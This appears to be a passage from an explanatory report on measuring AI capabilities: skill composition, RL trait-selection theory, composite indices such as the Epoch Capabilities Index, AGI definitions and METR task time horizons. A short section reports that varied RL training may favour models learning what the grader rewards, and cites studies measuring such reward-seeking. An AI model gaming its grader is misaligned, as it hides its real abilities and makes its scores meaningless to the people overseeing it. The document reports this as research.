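*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) gave models extra training on good texts that combined up to three skills. The models got better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills left out of that training. They seem to have learned something general about combining skills, which is closer to learning capacity than to a store of memorised combinations. The study also combined skills from different categories, because two rhetorical devices may be easier to fit together than a rhetorical device and a logical argument.

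These results support the claim that models can combine skills in new ways. They provide less support for the proposed link with loss, because a model might do well on Skill-Mix for other reasons, such as further training in following instructions. Fitting five devices into a short text is also different from solving a problem in five steps, where an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

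### Why a trait spreads

Reinforcement learning needs a separate theory because it rewards whole attempts instead of single tokens. In one common method, GRPO, a model makes several attempts at the same problem. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes the better attempts more likely. An attempt's *advantage* is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the average.

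*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how a behaviour will spread. In each batch of training, the behaviour gains

c × p × A

where p is the share of attempts that show it, A is their average advantage and c is a constant for the speed of learning. The gain is in the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, which determines how likely the model is to choose it over the alternatives.

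Suppose a behaviour earns one standard deviation more reward than its alternatives. If it appears in 10 per cent of attempts, its average advantage is 0.9 and it gains 0.09c. If it appears in 0.1 per cent, it gains only about 0.001c because selection has little variation to act on, as with the birds whose bills were nearly equal. If the difference in reward stays the same, the rarer behaviour needs about 75 times as many batches to reach half of all attempts.

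The report compares predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Including the reward advantage made the predictions more accurate. The behaviours studied were relevant to a model's safety and alignment, so it is less clear that the formula would work for a skill like mathematics.

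Although a rare behaviour spreads slowly, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can do more than strengthen what a model already does if enough successes occur. In its experiments, an agent had to notice that its usual approach was failing and switch to another. When too few groups of attempts contained a success, training only strengthened the usual approach. Above a threshold, the agent learned to switch and did so under other rules too, because a success under any rule strengthened the same mechanism. A steady increase in the training budget could therefore produce a sudden new ability. The experiments covered only this kind of switch. The researchers also took a first look at OLMo 3, an open language model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to train it on the task.

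*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its theory predicts that agents will begin with simple strategies that have high regret, meaning their reward falls far short of the best possible, and move to complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while a measure of the strategy's complexity rose. The steps appeared in continuous quantities, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have created them.

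### Many environments, one strategy

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A *trait* can be any recurring feature of a model's behaviour, such as a habit of checking its work. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

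An invented example shows why. A developer has enough computation for 10,000 batches, and two strategies are equally common at the start. One is a trick that works in a single environment, where each batch strengthens it by 0.3. The other works everywhere, but each batch strengthens it by only 0.1. If all the batches come from that one environment, the trick gains 3,000 and the general strategy 1,000. If the developer divides the batches equally among 100 environments, the trick is useful in only 100 of them and gains 30, while the general strategy still gains 1,000. (Real gains would shrink as one strategy took over, but the trick would still get far fewer chances.)

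The example assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. If nothing carried over, the model would have to learn the general strategy separately in each environment. The strategy would then lose its advantage, and training would favor the trick wherever it worked. Researchers have to measure how much carries over.

This theory gives a reason to expect varied training to produce broad abilities that no single environment calls for. Planning ahead and testing one's own answers are useful almost everywhere, but so is working out what the grader rewards. On this theory, training favours both kinds of strategy for the same reason, so developers can't tell from a high average reward which kind a model has learned.

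The evidence on grader-pleasing is mixed so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found more of it in later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3. Neither study compared varied and narrow training, so they don't directly test the prediction about variety.

### Models with infinitely many layers

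Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, treat a model's performance as a function of its data, parameters and training, and define emergence by what happens to performance as all three grow without bound. They say intelligence can emerge only if performance approaches a limit. Scaling laws then describe how quickly it approaches that limit.

Whether a limit exists depends mainly on how much each layer can increase the difference between two inputs. If every layer multiplied the difference by a factor of 1.1, a hundred layers would multiply it by nearly 14,000. At 0.9 per layer, the difference would almost vanish. Shu and colleagues prove that a limit exists only if, beyond some depth, the factor is no more than 1 and the layers become more and more alike. They conclude that models built like GPT-2 have a limit and models built like GPT-1 do not.

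This theory may help engineers judge whether they can safely add layers to a design, but it is much less informative about abilities. A stack of layers that each passed on its input unchanged would have a factor of exactly 1 and would settle immediately, but it would never learn to do anything. The theory also doesn't distinguish between a model that can add and one that can translate, so it can't explain why a fall in loss should bring one ability before another.

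### What counts as one skill?

The theories that do deal with particular abilities all treat skills or traits as units, but there is no agreed way to list these in advance. Ruth's ability to integrate might be one skill, or it might be a bundle that includes algebra, recognising which method to use and checking the result. Michaud and colleagues' model predicts that a network will acquire the ability suddenly if it is one quantum, but improve gradually if it is a bundle whose members differ in how often they are useful. The choice of unit also affects any forecast based on frequency, because "addition" is much more common in training text than "three-digit addition with carrying".

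Michaud and colleagues' method finds groups of tokens only after the network is trained, and the researcher decides how many groups to look for. Arora and Goyal avoid this problem by proving results that hold for any list of skills. They point out that scholars have named thousands of language skills and that models have surely learned others with no name. This makes their theory very general, but for the same reason Ruth's teacher can't use it to find out whether a given model can integrate. In reinforcement learning, researchers have to define a trait before they can count how often it occurs, so a strategy that nobody has thought of could spread without appearing in their measurements.

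## Composite scores: from many benchmarks to one number

A composite score combines many of the thousands of existing benchmark scores into one number. There is no agreed list of the skills a model might have, but a composite score can be calculated without one because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The reason is less clear. One ability might underlie all the scores, or developers might be improving many separate abilities at once.

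### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject, such as French, tended to do well in others, such as mathematics and music. He proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, contributed to all of them. This factor was an early example of a *latent ability*, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the pattern of scores on many tests.

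AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks ranked the same models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings, the median pair of benchmarks scored 0.73. Pairs from different categories, such as maths and programming, agreed almost as well (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence", or *g*, to refer to correlations like these, not simply to having many abilities. If every pupil in a class were equally brilliant at everything, they would all have many abilities, but *g* would have no differences between them to explain.

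Researchers often summarise such patterns with *principal component analysis*. Its first component is the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Suppose three benchmarks have equally spread scores and each pair has a correlation of 0.7. The first component is then the plain average, and it accounts for (1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or 80 per cent, of the variation. It would still account for a third if the benchmarks were unrelated, so finding a first component means little unless it accounts for much more of the variation than chance would produce.

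*Factor analysis* goes further and treats the latent ability as a cause of the scores. It divides each score into a part due to the ability and a part specific to the benchmark, including noise. In the confirmatory version, researchers specify in advance which abilities they think each benchmark draws on, then check how well the data fit that specification. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied this method to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard to separate real differences in capability from measurement noise, which they consider substantial.

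Studies differ on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes the conflict partly to test sets that leave out relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and machines may need different ones.

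Differences in the models' release dates also inflate the correlations. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the correlation almost disappears. Similarly, almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmark scores tend to be more correlated for this reason when they cover models from a wide range of release dates. A high correlation across six years of models therefore doesn't mean that two benchmarks will rank this month's releases similarly.

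### Forecasting GPT-4 from weaker models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used these correlations to make forecasts. They collected scores for 77 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families, and those within a family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in scale. The benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

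The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three for about 97 per cent. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within each model family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into capability.

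Their method fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's performance on a harder task from its component scores, without considering how much computation its training took. Two models with the same component scores should then do equally well on that task, even if one took ten times as much computation to train. This lets researchers fit one curve to dozens of models from different developers, whereas a single model family usually provides only three to five.

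With so many models, some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had called emergent turned out to be smooth S-curves. Ruan and colleagues predicted these curves using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. They also predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that these forecasts were more accurate than ones based on computation or parameter count.

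This is good evidence that some apparent jumps came from having too few models on the chart. But the method needs scores on the harder task from weaker models, and if all of them score close to zero, the curve could start to rise almost anywhere. The study also came out before reasoning models, which get much of their ability from reinforcement learning and longer computation on each answer. A forecaster today would have to check whether the old relationships between benchmarks still hold.

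### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero, although GPT-3 is far more capable. On WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale that covers both early and recent models. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

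The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. With a slope of 2, raising a model's capability from 1 to 2 has these effects:

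| Benchmark difficulty | Score at capability 1 | Score at capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% |

The same improvement adds 46 percentage points on the middle benchmark but only 10 on each of the others. Someone who looked only at the easiest benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped.

Slopes differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI's methodology page compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that has the same difficulty on the index. As a model's index score rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level better, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

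The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose, using invented scores, that an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 88 per cent on a hard one. A third model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 2, the third model is 1 unit above the old model, the hard benchmark is 1 unit above the third model, and the new model is 1 unit above the hard benchmark. The new model is therefore 3 units above the old one.

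With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version that gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included, because scores near the extremes carry little information about its capability.

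The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale, which was originally based on the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

That claim depends more on the formula than on the data. If we replaced every capability C with A = e^C and every difficulty D with B = e^D, the formula would become A^α ÷ (A^α + B^α). The predicted scores and the order of the models would stay exactly the same, but evenly spaced capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, with growing gaps between them. Since both scales predict the same scores, no benchmark result can show which one is right.

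The choice of benchmarks also affects the composite score. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, the method would give it roughly twice as much weight, even though no model's answers had changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest fitting the statistical model to individual questions instead. They couldn't do this because many benchmarks publish only average scores.

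### The index since 2024

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Small differences in score may not mean much. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

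In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. They extended this trend to forecast a score of 4.4 in October 2028. We can partly check the forecast by converting their units to points on today's index. GPT-5 scored 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their scale and scores 20 points above it on today's index, so one unit is about 24 points. The forecast for November 2026 is then about 167 points, which means Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of it. The conversion is approximate because Epoch has since added benchmarks and changed how it fits the data.

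They also converted their 2028 forecast into the length of task a model could finish, and got 17 weeks of human work, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide partly because the conversion is exponential. An error of 0.2 units in the score, or about 5 points on today's index, would roughly double or halve the estimated task length.

Ho and colleagues also used the index to estimate how quickly training methods improve. They measured how much capability rose with computation within three families of Llama models, then calculated how much better newer models were than computation alone would explain. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six every year. But the estimates varied widely between families, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

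Progress also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves by how well they predicted later data. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures, including the ECI. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

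Replacing the scale with its exponential would make even steady progress look like acceleration. An abrupt change in slope is better evidence because it would appear on either scale, but it is easy to detect one where none exists. When Ho and colleagues generated artificial data with steady progress, their method for detecting a doubling in speed still found one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

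### Eighteen scales

A single number can't help an employer who needs a model for one kind of work. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore use 18 scales, each representing a demand that a question can make on whoever answers it. For each scale, they wrote a rubric that people can understand and apply to any question. They also rate how hard it is to guess the right answer.

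Suppose a question about drug doses needs level 2 arithmetic and level 5 medical knowledge. A model at level 4 on both scales will probably get it wrong, and its profile shows the likely reason, which is that its medical knowledge is too low. A model at level 3 in arithmetic and level 6 in medicine will probably get it right. The ECI could only show which model tends to score higher.

The two methods also measure difficulty differently. The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it, so the difficulty is unknown until several models have taken it. A rubric rates a question's demands before any model has tried to answer it, and the ratings don't change when better models come out. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to build an *assessor*, a program that predicts whether a model will answer a given question correctly. They report high predictive power on new questions,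 including ones from unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The ratings are also useful because many benchmarks mix different demands. If a mathematics benchmark uses long, complicated wording, a low score on it could reflect poor reading.

Someone still has to choose the 18 scales and decide what counts as level 4. The profile also misses any ability the rubrics leave out, such as willingness to admit ignorance.

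### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AGI to have at least the breadth and depth of ability found in an educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts tests based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human ability into broad areas that researchers identified from people's scores on many tests. The paper scores ten areas drawn from this theory, each worth up to 10 points, for a maximum total of 100.

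| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Some accounts give GPT-5's total as 58. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the definition for fixing its areas in advance, so nobody can drop the ones where a favoured system does badly. But the theory doesn't determine how to adapt the tests for machines or how to weight them, and those choices affect the total. The definition also doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions.

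*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide the complete absence of one ability behind great strength in another. For example, Henry Molaison could not form lasting memories of events, but his total would have been 90 if he had scored full marks in everything except storing memories. A future model with the same gap could also score 90, although it would forget everything it learned on the job unless somebody gave it notes.

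An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It is zero whenever any area scores zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, and the total would not show the large improvement in mathematics and reasoning. Any compromise between the two averages requires judging how much a missing ability matters. In this scheme, the dispute over whether lasting learning is central to intelligence becomes a dispute over whether storing memories should count for 10 per cent of the total.

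### One ability or many investments?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

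The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a similar objection to Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 70 of them. Two benchmarks will share 49 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. Principal component analysis would then find a large general component, even though no general ability exists.

Epoch's analysis of recent benchmarks gives a little support to the contingent view. Its first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. Models scored higher on the second component, which was only borderline significant, if they were good at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents,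 and this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

Comparing models with people shows the limits of a single scale more clearly. People do far better than GPT-4o on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but GPT-4o does better than skilled non-specialists on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ECI formula gives the more capable test-taker a higher expected score on every benchmark, so no pair of capability scores for GPT-4o and these people can fit both results.

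An experiment could distinguish between the two worlds better than more correlations could. A developer could train two copies of a model identically, give one extra training in programming, and test both on unrelated subjects. If the extra training raised the scores on everything, that would support the deep view. Developers spend heavily on training environments for individual industries, which suggests that they don't expect one kind of training to be enough. But they might also buy these environments if training in one industry helped with all the others.

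### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to divide them into types or weight each type. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different result.

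Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that using human abilities as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because humans are also good at only a small range of things. We can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would share. Optical illusions fool people, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Yet when tiny changes to a picture make an image classifier mistake one object for another, critics have taken this as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think we can't infer that a system is unintelligent from one absurd mistake, or that it is broadly capable from a high score on an IQ test.

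Their argument is strongest when two systems have different strengths. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, every reasonable weighting will rank it at least as high. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten areas of *A Definition of AGI*, so its higher total doesn't depend on weighting the areas equally. A single scale can therefore be reliable for comparing models several years apart but arbitrary for comparing current rivals.

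Current rivals do have uneven profiles. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports separate index scores for different subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although at the time it led Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar weakness on a different benchmark. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it came top overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, but was bad at software engineering.

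A composite can also hide how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, the first gives 240 wrong answers and the second gives 16, and each admits it doesn't know the rest. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rate them equal, and so would any composite of such benchmarks, even though a doctor looking up drug doses would much prefer the second.

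### Prediction without a single cause

A number can predict well even if it doesn't correspond to any single cause. For example, a teacher who knows a child's age can make a good guess about the child's reading, arithmetic and handwriting, even though age is not an ability. The ECI can be useful in the same way if Epoch's contingent world is the real one.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their score could predict the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest. The score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of task length. GPQA alone accounted for 75 per cent, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent. FrontierMath did better, at 97 per cent, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a task-length measurement, so its result could easily be luck.

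The composite works partly because errors tend to cancel out. If nine benchmarks measure the same thing with independent errors of equal size, the error in their average is a third as large. But errors that all the benchmarks share don't cancel, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is mostly about abilities that the whole set leaves out.

The predictions also depend on new models resembling the old ones. General-purpose models have improved at many things at once, so those that score high in mathematics have usually scored high in programming too. A model trained only on chemistry would break this pattern. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on the index despite being very capable in their own field.

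A high rank also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index can rank those two above the other four, but no score on its scale marks that standard.

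## Task time horizons and forecasts

A score of 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to someone who doesn't know how other models score. Hours of work are easier to picture, so METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

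A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

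### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original study used 170 of them, drawn from two existing collections (RE-Bench and HCAST) and a new set of 66 short tasks. Each task has clear instructions, and a computer can mark the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one programmer takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is 60 minutes rather than the ordinary average of 75. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

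Next, the model attempts every task, currently six times each, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, H is the horizon and β is the slope. The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

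Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of completing it is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 12 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance, the task has to be 1.39 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 23 minutes long.

Real slopes can be flatter. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's time horizons for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply a slope of about 0.57. At that slope, GPT-5 would succeed on 24 per cent of tasks four times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, twice as many as in the first example, but it would also fail more of the short tasks.

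The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. A model with a 60-minute horizon would then complete 6 per cent of four-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon would be 19 minutes. This assumption suits long tasks in which any mistake causes failure. But it would give GPT-5 an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes instead of the measured 25, so a constant failure rate can't fully explain that model's results.

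The choice of curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. At a 99 per cent success rate, GPT-5's time horizon would be about two minutes on Ord's curve and about 30 seconds on METR's. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### From two hours to a working week

In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

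The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they double. METR ignores failed human attempts, and including them raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

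The choice of tasks affects the trend more. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, just inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 50 minutes |
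| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the original study. The last two rows are much less certain than the others. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at one doubling every four months.

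The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. It contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the fitted slope. A model that succeeds on 80 per cent of 16-hour tasks would have a horizon of 42 hours with a slope of 1, and 88 hours with GPT-5's slope. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

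In November 2026, METR published a new task suite in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite relies on estimates of how long its longest tasks would take a person. Measuring those times properly would be slow and expensive, since three people each doing fifty week-long tasks would need 6,000 hours in total.

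### Hours as a measure of difficulty

Some tasks that take people a long time are easy for a computer. Ord gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of problems that people solve quickly but that are hard for AI systems. If human time isn't a good measure of difficulty for a model, the time horizon may have little *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

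In METR's data, task length only partly predicts whether a model will succeed. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. A user with a two-hour task therefore learns less from the model's time horizon than from knowing whether the model has done that kind of task before.

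Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at the same question with results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, whereas METR had assumed that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose almost as METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range some time between 2019 and 2025 and are now well beyond it, so part of the growth in those years may have required less improvement than it appears to on the chart.

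Ord replies to doubts about measuring tasks by human time that the measure puts very different tasks on a common scale and produces a strikingly clear trend, which suggests that it measures something real. But a clear trend, like correlated benchmark scores, can't establish what is being measured.

*BRIDGE* (2026) reverses the method. It estimates each task's difficulty from how models perform on it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. Testers could then avoid timing people on every new benchmark. But the method assumes that difficulty relates to time in the same way on the new tasks, which is the point in dispute.

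### How far the trend reaches

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in a forecast. Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon today.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 hours | 43 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 256 hours |

Kwa and colleagues predicted that if their trend held and applied to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.5 doublings from o3's 110 minutes, which would take just under four years at seven months per doubling. Progress has been faster. From a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, a month is about two doublings away, which would take until spring 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or late 2027 at seven.

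In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The older trend had implied slightly less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But a short record can't rule out gradual acceleration. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. After a year, a four-hour horizon would have grown to 42 hours, not very different from the 32 hours that steady four-month doubling would give, but after 40 months it would be infinite.

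*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, used an accelerating curve of this kind. When GPT-5 came out, a reader of tdo's post pointed out that the curve showed an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5's was 25 minutes. This was good evidence against that curve, though a slower acceleration could still fit.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

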